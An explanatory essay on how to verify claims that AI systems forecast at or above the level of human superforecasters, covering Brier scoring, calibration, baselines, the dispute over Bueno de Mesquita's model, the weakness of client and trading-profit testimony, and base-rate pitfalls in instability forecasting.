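# Verifying claims of superhuman AI forecasting when outcomes are slow and ambiguous

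## What would it mean for an AI to forecast better than humans?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating how likely future events are by weighing news, history and argument, rather than by running a statistical model on a table of data. For a long time, hardly anyone checked how accurate these forecasts were. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political experts and checking them against the outcomes, and a research arm of the US intelligence services later ran a large tournament of the same kind. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can now make these forecasts too. Given a question and a way to search the news, a model returns a probability, and some developers and commentators hold that these probabilities are as good as those of the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*,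 a blog post of July 2026, makes this claim in its title.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments). In October, Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave the scores as 68.8 for the best systems, 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people, on an index that runs to 100. In a live contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of paid professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of bots, but chance could explain the gap (Metaculus, *FutureEval spring results*, 2026).

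### How to score a probability

A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a 30% chance that the government of a named country will fall before 1 July. Settlement is the decision on whether the event happened by that date (forecasting platforms call this "resolution"), and a forecast's horizon is the time from the forecast to the settlement date. Judging a forecaster takes a series of forecasts, because events with a 30% chance sometimes happen and usually don't, so no outcome can prove a single 30% forecast wrong.

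The standard measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. The Brier score, in the form most people now use, takes the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the squares over all the questions:

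Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the gap removes any reward for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters always expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. The unsquared gap is not strictly proper, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting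 100%.

Brier scores from different papers can be compared only if they use the same version of the formula. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors over every possible answer, so a yes-or-no question counts once for "yes" and again for "no", and the worst score is 2. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the intelligence tournament, kept that version. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives 0.125 as the score for a 75% forecast of an event that happened. The usual formula today, which counts the error once, gives 0.0625.

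ForecastBench publishes another scale, the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, calculates it by taking the square root of the Brier score, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100, so that perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. The index is not a percentage of correct answers, although it looks like one. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time, but gets an index of 51. The index scores of 68.9 and 68.8 correspond to Brier scores of about 0.0967 and 0.0973.

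An average Brier score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Suppose three of ten shaky governments fall within the year. One forecaster gives each of the ten a 30% chance of falling. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the events given a 30% chance happened, but they have no discrimination, because they don't separate the governments that fell from the ones that survived. Their Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster gives 60% to the three that fall and 40% to the seven that survive. These forecasts are badly calibrated, since the events given 60% always happened and the events given 40% never did, but they separate the two groups perfectly. Their Brier score is 0.16. A foreign ministry deciding where to thin out its embassy staff would find the second set far more useful, because the first gives it no way to tell which governments are at greater risk.

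Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that language models hedge toward 50%, giving perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. The researchers correct for this with a formula that pushes the probabilities away from 50%. Such a formula can't improve discrimination, because if a system gives two countries the same probability, their corrected probabilities will also be the same.

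There remains the difficulty of the questions. Anyone can get a superb Brier score by forecasting that rare events won't happen, which is why meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international body of weather scientists, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

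The baseline is a simple rival forecast, such as the base rate (how often events of this class happen) or "no change". A skill of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they did no better than the baseline, and a negative figure means they did worse. In an example from Brier's paper, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, and it rained three times out of ten. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. The doubling cancels out in the ratio, which is one good reason to prefer it. But nobody knew beforehand that it would rain exactly three times. A baseline that used a long-run rate of 20% would have scored 0.44, making the same forecasts look slightly more skilful.

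### Better than which humans?

Whether an AI appears to forecast well can depend on the baseline. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model it had tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The model's skill score was about 0.60 relative to always forecasting 50%, but about −0.25 relative to the superforecasters. Whether a model counts as "superhuman" also depends on the baseline, and the term has at least five possible meanings.

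The easiest standard to meet is "better than the public". GPT-4.5 already met it, though it trailed superforecasters by a quarter. The median forecast of ordinary participants fell from second on the ForecastBench leaderboard to 22nd in the year to that October, below several AI systems.

"Better than domain experts" may be a less demanding standard than it sounds. Mellers and colleagues describe Tetlock's early study, in which professionals in 1988 gave probabilities for political events up to five years away and often struggled to beat simple actuarial models. An AI may therefore beat a panel of regional specialists whom a base rate would also have beaten. Direct comparisons are possible when experts give numerical forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares expert forecasts with those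 of the Metaculus community and three commercial AI systems. However, the expert forecasts cover only six events, far too few to rank the forecasters.

An AI could also be compared with an individual superforecaster. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Tetlock's book on the subject, Tetlock gave that name to the sixty most accurate of the roughly 2,800 people who joined the Good Judgment Project, or about 2%. The difficulty of beating a superforecaster therefore depends on which one is chosen, since the sixtieth is easier to beat than the first.

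A group of superforecasters is much harder to beat than a typical member, because combining forecasts reduces error. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the average of their forecasts, 75%, has a squared error of only 0.0625. Under this scoring, the averaged forecast always does at least as well as its members do on average, and the gain grows with their disagreement. Commentators often confuse the individual with the pool. Harford attributes the 68.9 on ForecastBench to "the typical superforecaster", but the benchmark's own label for that entry is the superforecaster median forecast, which is a pool. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post objected that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model. The objection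 is partly right for a bare model answering once, but less so for specialised systems, which are pools themselves. The one that Alur and colleagues built, for example, runs several agents on each question and reconciles their answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, distinguishes the two human opponents and predicts that bots will approach the level of individual professionals before that of the professional team.

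The remaining benchmark is the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. A price of 63 cents is therefore a forecast of roughly 63%. When many people trade, the price combines what they know. But AI trades now move prices too, so the benchmark is no longer purely human. Astral Codex Ten describes a founder who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months.

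These five have no fixed order of difficulty. According to figures from Tetlock collected in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, teams of ordinary forecasters in that project beat the simple wisdom of the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If the percentages refer to Brier scores, as AI Impacts infers, the superforecaster teams had somewhere between a half and three-fifths of the crowd's error. For the Bridgewater system, however, the market was harder to match than the superforecasters were. Alur and colleagues describe the system's performance as equal to that of superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, although they found only that there was no statistically detectable difference, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration of parity. On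 a separate set of 1,610 questions from busy markets, the system did slightly worse than the market price. Averaging its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so a forecaster can do worse than the market and still be worth consulting.

### Why strategic questions are harder to score

Most of this evidence comes from questions that settle quickly and cleanly. Metaculus's examples of typical questions from its spring 2026 contest include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Elections and interest-rate decisions have similar advantages, since the date is usually known, there is a long record of earlier cases, and an official body announces the result. Many of the questions that occupy governments settle more slowly or less clearly, such as whether a regime will fall, a rival will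 build up its forces, or a treaty will hold.

Long-range forecasts take years to check. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040, and got 7% and 8.8%; a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement proves little, because all three may share the same mistake, and nobody will find out for fourteen years, when the AI systems will be obsolete. Meanwhile, existing scores come from questions that settle quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's settled questions lean toward the shortest horizons. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company and has an interest in making this point, but any new test will have the same lean, since its long-range questions cannot have settled yet.

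Checking a probability takes many similar cases, and few strategic cases are alike. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of war to each of twenty unrelated crises. On average two will end in war, but there is a 12% chance that none will, which would make the forecaster look alarmist, and a 13% chance that four or more will, which would make the forecaster look complacent. If the crises share a cause, the number of wars will vary even more. A single case is even less informative. The same two systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. A government might plan differently on each figure, yet if the treaty never comes, the Brier scores will be 0.0001 and about 0.0005. Pooling unlike questions gives a larger sample, but the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research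 warns that it can hide differences in performance and skew results toward the most common conditions, which in forecasting contests are seldom wars or treaties.

People also dispute what happened. Weather scientists can mostly ignore the errors in their rain gauges, which are small compared with the errors in the forecasts, but political events often have no comparable measurement. People can disagree about whether a government has fallen if the prime minister resigns and the same coalition carries on under a successor, or whether a rival has armed if it has every component of a weapon but keeps them in separate buildings. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the judge rules that the event happened and 0.64 if the judge rules that it didn't. Even the question about colds was ambiguous. The human superforecaster's range of 5% to 10% reflected an ambiguity in the wording, and one of the AI systems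 pointed out that the United States has no routine count of colds across the population that could settle the question.

Last, a forecast may change the outcome, because ministers, generals and investors act on forecasts. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. Suppose an intelligence service puts the chance of an attack within the month at 70%, the government reinforces the border, and no attack comes. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. It may have been a false alarm, or it may have helped prevent the attack. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had done nothing.

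## What is a success rate worth when it comes from the forecaster or its clients?

Decades before language models were used to forecast politics, a computer model had a reputation for predicting political events correctly 90% of the time. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, created the model and sold forecasts to companies and the US government. The 90% figure came from one of his customers, the Central Intelligence Agency. Bueno de Mesquita and Philip Tetlock had a long argument about whether it showed any unusual ability. AI forecasting companies now ask the public to trust much the same kind of evidence.

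### The model and the CIA's figures

The model treats a political decision as a negotiation among self-interested people who can bargain with and threaten each other. An analyst puts the possible outcomes on a numerical scale and lists everyone who will try to influence the decision. In a 2009 talk, Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneer's Game*, Bueno de Mesquita said the newest version needs four numbers for each player: the position they say they want, the influence they could exert, the priority they give the issue, and how firmly they will hold out rather than compromise. Earlier versions used only the first three. The numbers usually come from specialists on the country. According to a magazine profile quoted in the blog post *Computer game theory models*, Bueno de Mesquita would interview four or five experts about 20 or 30 players, though he sometimes worked from newspapers and journals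 instead.

Suppose a government is deciding how much of a fuel subsidy to abolish, from 0 (none of it) to 100 (all of it). The finance ministry wants 90, with an influence of 60 and a priority of 50. The unions want 10, with an influence of 40 and a priority of 90. The president wants 50, with an influence of 100 and a priority of 30. Multiplying influence by priority gives weights of 3,000, 3,600 and 3,000, and the weighted average of the three positions is 47.5. The model also simulates rounds of bargaining, in which the players work out whom they can persuade or coerce and their positions shift, to predict an outcome on the same scale.

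Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used the model at the agency, compared its forecasts with those of the experts who had supplied its data. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) reports that the model and the experts both pointed in the right direction about 90% of the time. The famous 90% figure therefore gives no reason to prefer the model to the experts. The model was more precise, though. About 60% of its forecasts were what Feder called bull's eyes, twice as many as the experts managed. In a 2007 profile published by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita was a senior fellow, Feder said that the agency's analyses were vague by comparison even when they were right.

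Precision matters to a government that has to decide how much to concede. But the results of the comparison depend partly on the format of the forecast. An analyst who writes that the government "will probably make some concessions" cannot hit a bull's eye, however much the analyst knows, because that takes a specific number, which the model always produces. It would have been fairer to ask the experts for a number on the same scale.

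In his talk, Bueno de Mesquita added that the model and the experts disagreed about half the time, and that when they did, the model was right and the experts were wrong. The 90% figures imply a much smaller advantage than that suggests. If the experts predicted the right direction in nine cases out of ten, they got it wrong in only one. So in most of the disagreements, both must have predicted the right direction, with the model closer to the actual outcome.

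### Two critics

In *Reading tarot on K Street*, a 2009 review of three books on forecasting, Tetlock was more generous to Bueno de Mesquita than to most forecasters, calling his record impressive and noting that he was rare among social scientists in tracking his accuracy at all. But he thought the 90% figure meant very little by itself. A weather forecaster in Phoenix can do as well by never predicting rain, and anyone can predict every war by predicting war all the time. A buyer can't distinguish skill from these strategies without knowing how hard the questions were and how many false alarms the model raised. And if enough pundits make enough predictions, a few will have outstanding records by luck.

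His other objection was that beating individual experts is easy, since averaging their forecasts usually does it. Dan Gardner and Tetlock returned to this point two years later in an online debate, Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). They wrote that an average often beats 80% or more of the people who went into it, so a model that outperforms 80% of its experts may have added nothing. They wanted the model to compete against the same experts' average forecast and the strongest rival methods available. A neutral referee would publish the scoring rules beforehand and all the data afterwards.

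Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, doubted that game theory helped at all. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), he gave people descriptions of six real conflicts they were unlikely to recognise, some of them disguised, and asked what the parties had decided. Game theorists got 37% of their forecasts right, people using unaided judgement got 28%, and groups who acted out the conflict in assigned roles got 64%. Green also emailed 474 addresses he had used to recruit game theorists, asking for evidence that their methods predict real conflicts. None of the 18 replies, several of them automatic, contained substantive evidence.

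The small lead that game theorists had over ordinary judgement did not last. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) used eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research, and found game theorists right 31% of the time and students 32%. These studies don't directly test Bueno de Mesquita's model, since Green's game theorists used whatever methods they liked, and six or eight conflicts are few. They do mean that being based on game theory is not in itself a reason to trust the model. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, the paper that Bueno de Mesquita later answered, Green (2002) suggested that advocates of game theory repeat the research themselves. The paper also used Feder's findings to argue that the model and the CIA's experts had done equally well, which is true for the direction of outcomes but omits Feder's findings on bull's eyes.

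### Bueno de Mesquita's reply

To show that his forecasts had not been on easy questions, Bueno de Mesquita listed 18 questions to which the CIA and others had applied the model. They include who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed, and what policy Egypt would adopt toward Israel. Few people would call these easy, but the list omits the forecasts, and the years in which the CIA asked the questions remain classified. How hard a question is depends on when someone asks it. For example, the Soviet coup of 1991 collapsed within three days, and a forecast made on the last day would deserve little credit.

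His published forecasts are better evidence, because publication fixes the wording and the date. In 1984 he published a forecast that Khamenei and Rafsanjani would together lead Iran after Khomeini's death, although Khomeini had chosen a different successor. According to the Hoover Institution profile, Iran specialists denounced him at a conference, but the forecast proved correct five years later. In Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011), he urged other researchers to "dare to be embarrassed" in the same way, and complained that most of them never did.

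Like anyone who publishes forecasts, he was sometimes wrong. At the Carnegie Council in October 2009, he said that the coming Copenhagen climate summit would produce a meaningless agreement, and he later counted that forecast as a success. He also said that Khamenei would step down, probably in two years, but Khamenei was still in office more than a decade later. Two forecasts from one talk are too few to give a success rate. To get one from the hundreds he published, someone would have to collect them all, including the failures, and compare them with rival forecasts for the same events.

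Researchers have done something close to this for decisions of the European Union. By Bueno de Mesquita's own account, his model did better than its rivals in a 1994 comparison but worse in a larger one in 2006. His newest model then did better on the 2006 data, though he acknowledged that another group's new model might be better still. Christopher Achen, who took part in the 2006 study, found that the weighted average of the players' opening positions (the 47.5 in the subsidy example) did about as well as any of the elaborate models, or better.

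Bueno de Mesquita answered Achen with nine EU issues for which he had all four inputs. His model missed the actual outcome by 8.9% on average, and the weighted average missed by 11.8%. This advantage depended entirely on the experts' estimates of how willing each player was to compromise. When he replaced those estimates with the same middling value for everyone, the model's average error rose to 21.9%, almost twice that of the weighted average. Across all 162 issues in the 2006 data, where he had no such estimates, the errors were nearly equal, at 22.8% for the model and 22.5% for the weighted average. He argued that 125 of these issues were a poor fit for his theory because the EU already had a policy to fall back on. On the other 37, his model had the lower average error even without the estimates, 16.9% against 19.4%. His argument may well be right, but he divided the issues this way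 when the outcomes were already available.

### The test against "no change"

He also compared the model with a simple forecast that nothing would change. He used scores from Polity, a data set that rates countries from autocratic to democratic, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. He gave the model 1980 data on about 100 countries, with national income as a proxy for influence. Each round of bargaining counted as one year, so the model predicted a score for every country in every year from 1981 to 2008. The no-change forecast repeated each country's 1980 score throughout.

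The errors below are in points on the 100-point scale. The median is the middle error when all the errors are sorted by size, so a few very large errors barely affect it.

| Period | Mean error: model | Mean error: "no change" | Median error: model | Median error: "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 | 15 | 10 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 | 12 | 15 |

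"No change" was the more accurate forecast in the first decade, with half the model's mean error. Bueno de Mesquita explains that the model was early, predicting changes that came only with the end of the Cold War. But a dated forecast is wrong if the event comes years late, and a government planning for 1985 would have done better to assume that nothing would change. In the 1990s the model had the lower mean error and "no change" had the lower median error. The model was better on both measures only after 2000.

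Bueno de Mesquita ran the test around 2010, when all 28 years were over, so the lead that appears after twenty years is less remarkable than it would be if the model had made its forecasts in advance. He was careful to use no data from after 1980, but the rule for estimating how willing each government was to change came from a theory that he and a colleague published in 2009. Anyone devising such a theory after 1989 knew that the Soviet bloc had collapsed and that many dictatorships had become democracies. That knowledge can shape a model's rules even if all its data are old. Tests of AI systems on past events have a similar problem called temporal leakage, in which information from after the cutoff date reaches the forecaster.

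In another of his comparisons, the model correctly predicted whether the democracy score would change between 1980 and 2008 for 90 of 98 countries. It predicted no change for 22 countries. Exactly 22 countries in his data had a perfect democracy score in 1980, and he had given all of these a flexibility of zero because his theory implied that full democracies stay as they are. If these are the same 22 countries, the bargaining simulation added nothing to the result, because a simple rule that full democracies won't change and all other countries will at some point in 28 years would have produced identical forecasts.

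By 2011 the two sides agreed on open testing. In Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods*, Bueno de Mesquita offered to enter the intelligence services' forecasting tournament and said he had already given Tetlock dozens of his students' forecasts to score. He worried about the format, though, because his method needs a range of possible outcomes. He found yes-or-no questions uninteresting because they leave no room for compromise.

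### Why client testimony inflates accuracy

Much of the evidence for the model came from customers, or from Bueno de Mesquita's account of what customers had found, rather than from such contests. He says, for example, that he "won" a 2003 competition in which a US defence agency put the same questions about al-Qaeda to about six forecasting methods. Tetlock was asking for just this kind of contest, but the winner's statement is not an adequate substitute without the scores.

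Even the number of forecasts behind the 90% is uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita told the Carnegie Council that the CIA had studied more than 1,200 applications of the model. Feder, in the Hoover Institution profile, spoke of tests on "scores of issues". These may be counts of different things, but the number affects how precise the 90% is. If 90% of 60 independent forecasts are right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and with 1,200 it is less than 2. The same profile reports that the model was 97% accurate on 21 decisions of the European Community. That can't be a simple percentage of decisions forecast correctly, because 20 out of 21 is 95% and 21 out of 21 is 100%.

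A success rate can mislead more when the total number of cases is unknown than when it is small. Suppose a consultant is right for 60 of 100 clients, and 80% of the satisfied clients but only 10% of the disappointed ones are willing to describe their experience. The public then hears about 48 successes and four failures, so the consultant appears to be right 92% of the time even though nobody has lied.

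Clients also choose the questions. Bueno de Mesquita's firm charged at least $50,000 for a project with two issues. That counts in his favour, because few companies would pay so much to learn something obvious. But a forecaster and a client also tend to settle on problems that suit the method. He declined to forecast the stock market, for instance, because buyers and sellers don't coerce each other. This is sensible, but it means a success rate from commissioned work applies to the kind of question both parties thought worth commissioning, and a new client with a different kind of question learns little from it.

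Confidentiality then makes all this impossible to check. The firm kept its list of current clients secret, and companies in a lawsuit or a merger have good reasons to insist on that, but it means no outsider can find the clients who were disappointed.

When the forecaster also gives advice, the outcome is no longer an independent check on the forecast. The Kellogg School of Management (2010) quotes Bueno de Mesquita telling an audience, "If you can predict, you can often engineer the outcome". His firm's main figure for lawsuits was that its clients' settlements were on average 40% better than the best their attorneys thought achievable. The figure has no baseline, because nobody settled the same lawsuits without the model. Lawyers may give cautious estimates so that their clients won't be disappointed, and the companies that hire a consultant may be the ones with the most cautious lawyers.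 If settlements reached without the model also beat the lawyers' estimates by 40%, the model contributed nothing. A firm with enough cases could test this by advising on a random half of them and comparing the settlements with those in the other half.

A client's change of mind is weaker evidence still. Bueno de Mesquita told the Carnegie Council about an intelligence official who disputed his briefing on Iran's nuclear programme in August 2007, lost two nights' sleep over it, and then wrote an official estimate that reversed the earlier one. The briefing may have been very useful, since it made the official re-examine an opinion he couldn't defend, but his reversal shows that the model was persuasive, not that its forecast was accurate. Praise from eminent people has the same limit. *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) quotes the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that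 Bueno de Mesquita's work had demonstrated the power of game theory for prediction. Arrow's opinion is a good reason to take the method seriously, but it doesn't replace the missing count of failures.

### Trading profits as evidence

AI forecasting companies in 2026 have a more persuasive kind of testimonial in the money they say they have made. The founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, about turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, and Alexander believed it. Another company, FutureSearch, told him it was beating the stock market by 25%, and prediction markets by similar margins.

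A trading record avoids some of the problems with client testimony. The exchange, rather than the trader, records the time and price of each trade and decides who won, and the trader loses money on bad forecasts. The Kalshi figure is a gain of about 57,000 times the original stake (the blog post rounds this up to 100,000). It would be very hard to explain by luck if it described the only account anyone had tried. If every price on the exchange were exactly right, someone who started with $35 and added nothing would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million, whatever their betting strategy.

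But luck could again explain the result if many people tried, or if one company ran many accounts. If 57,000 people each made the boldest possible bets with $35, one of them could be expected to end up with $2 million, and that is the person the public would hear about. An auditor would therefore need records of every account the company opened, including those it closed at a loss, and of every deposit and withdrawal. The auditor would also have to establish whether the AI chose the trades or people overruled it.

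If a complete audit confirmed the profit, it would show that, after fees, the trader had repeatedly bought contracts for less than they were worth. But the size of the profit is a poor measure of how much better the forecasts were than the market's, because a small advantage can produce a large profit over many bets. Suppose contracts that cost 50 cents pay a dollar 55% of the time. A trader who knows this and stakes a tenth of the account on each one would typically turn $35 into $2 million after about 2,200 bets, or roughly ten a day for seven months, ignoring fees and limits on how much the trader could buy at that price. Yet the trader's expected Brier score on those contracts would be 0.2475, against 0.25 for the market price. An improvement that small would be hard to detect in most forecasting contests.

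Astral Codex Ten gives a similar explanation. Plenty of people can beat a prediction market, but they need hours to find a mispriced contract and work out the right price, while an AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. The founder said he could not repeat the feat because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. So even a genuine record may reflect an opportunity that no longer exists.

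Some trading profits have little to do with forecasting. A program can buy a contract seconds after the news breaks, before slower traders react, or buy on one exchange and sell at a higher price on another. It can also exploit settlement rules that differ from what most traders assume. Someone auditing the account would have to examine the individual trades, not just the balance, to separate these profits from those earned by forecasting.

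The trader also picks the questions, just as clients do. An AI that finds 100 mispriced contracts and ignores 10,000 others can make a fortune without being able to forecast the others well. A foreign ministry can't be this selective, because it has to ask about the crisis it is facing, which may have no market. A seven-month trading record also contains no settled forecasts about events several years away.

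The claim about the stock market is harder to interpret. FutureSearch described its portfolio as market-neutral, meaning it balances bets on rising shares with bets on falling ones so that its return doesn't depend on the market as a whole. "Beating the market by 25%" is an odd measure of success for such a portfolio. It is more useful to know how long the portfolio ran, how much risk it took, and how its return compares with the interest on cash. Alexander acknowledged that the result could be luck.

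Open contests make a forecaster's weak results public along with its strong ones. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions for people and bots, and was around 40th partway through the summer one. Neither placing is enough to establish how good the system is. But if the company had been reporting its own results to prospective customers, it could have mentioned only the spring placing.

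People who sell human forecasts also have interests, including Good Judgment when it criticises the AI tests. Alexander estimates that commissioning a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. His question to FutureSearch's system cost $8 and took five minutes. Tetlock had an interest too, since he was leading a team in the intelligence tournament while recommending tournaments as the way to judge forecasters. These interests don't make their criticisms wrong, but a buyer should ask them for the same evidence.

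Established forecasters of any kind have little reason to submit to independent testing. Gardner and Tetlock explained why in Cato Unbound, though they were writing about famous pundits. A pundit who does badly in a fair contest loses their reputation, and one who does fairly well will probably still be little better than their readers and a bit worse than a formula that extends recent trends. Gardner and Tetlock hoped for an independent body that would rate forecasters as consumer magazines rate products. They thought it would be difficult to find pundits willing to make testable claims, or anyone to pay for the ratings. They wrote that government money would be a problem, so they asked for volunteers.

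## When does a high hit rate show no skill?

Even a complete and audited success rate can be worthless as evidence of skill when events are rare. If 2% of countries have a coup in a typical year, 1,000 country-years (each one country observed for one year) would include 20 coups and 980 quiet years. Someone who always forecasts "no coup" would be right 98% of the time but miss every coup. Brier scores, where lower is better, have the same problem. Giving every country a 2% chance scores 0.0196, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, and takes no knowledge of any particular country. The CIA's 90% figure is hard to interpret for the same reason.

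A warning system that catches 90% of coups and wrongly flags 10% of quiet country-years would catch 18 of the 20 coups but also flag 98 quiet country-years. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 15.5%, would be right. Across all country-years, the system would be right 90% of the time, which is less often than if it always forecast "no coup".

The system is still useful. A flagged country has a 15.5% chance of a coup and an unflagged one about 0.2%. Forecasting those probabilities scores 0.0172, a skill of about 12% relative to always forecasting 2%. But a minister who hears that the system "catches 90% of coups" may take each alarm to mean a 90% chance of one. Forecasting 90% for every flagged country would score about 0.08, four times as bad as always forecasting 2%.

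### Precision, recall and the ROC curve

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15.5%. Recall is the share of events that the system caught, here 90%. Either is easy to raise alone, because flagging every country gives a recall of 100%, and flagging only the most obvious case may give a precision of 100%. Researchers therefore often combine them in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The coup system's F1 score is about 0.26 out of 1.

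Most models give each country a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the share of quiet countries wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen coup country has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen quiet one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The coup system, which only sorts countries into flagged and unflagged, gets 0.90.

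A low base rate inflates accuracy the most, because always predicting "no event" is nearly always right. It doesn't change recall or the ROC area, so both can mislead readers about how often alarms are right. If half of all countries had coups and the system still caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other countries, the ROC area would still be 0.90, but precision would be 90% instead of 15.5%. Precision does fall when events are rare, so a buyer of warnings should always ask for it.

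### A model with 80% accuracy

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, built one of the best-known models of political crises. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) counted 141 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, the overthrow of democracies and mass killings by governments. Outbreaks began in 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years. The model forecasts them two years ahead from regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. Partial democracies split between hostile factions were at the highest risk.

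To build the model, the researchers matched each of 117 outbreaks with three stable country-years from the same region and year. Medical researchers use this design to study rare diseases, and it is a sensible way to find risk factors. The researchers set the alarm level so that the model missed outbreaks and raised false alarms at about the same rate. It then classified 80.3% of the outbreaks and 81.8% of the stable cases correctly, which is why it is known for "over 80% accuracy".

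In that sample, however, outbreaks made up a quarter of the cases instead of 2%, so about 60% of the alarms were right. The stable cases also came only from countries with at least seven quiet years in a row. This left out countries just emerging from a crisis or about to enter one, which are probably the hardest to classify.

Goldstone and colleagues also ran a much more realistic test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model's weights from earlier years only, ranked all eligible countries by risk, and flagged the top fifth.

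| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model caught 86% of the outbreaks and correctly left 81% of the stable cases unflagged, about the same as before. But only 7% of its alarms were followed by an outbreak. Forecasting stability everywhere would have been right 98.3% of the time, compared with 81% for the model. Among the tenth of cases with the highest risk scores, 87% in the matched sample had an outbreak two years later, compared with about 11% worldwide (14 of about 125 country-years).

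The model is still useful. It caught 18 outbreaks, while flagging a fifth of the cases at random would have caught about four. An agency able to watch 25 countries a year would have found the list valuable, provided it expected only about two of them to have an outbreak on schedule. The model also did better than a well-known rival, which got about 71% of each group right on the same matched data. But the model's Brier skill is small. Giving flagged countries a 7.2% chance and unflagged ones 0.3% yields a skill of just under 5% relative to always forecasting the overall rate. Even that overstates the model's skill, because nobody knew those two percentages beforehand.

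The test was also a backtest, and the researchers had chosen the four risk factors using data up to 2003. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (*The Future is a Moving Target*, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. That may be right, but choosing the risk factors using data from the test period could have contributed to the same pattern.

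### Contests against "no change"

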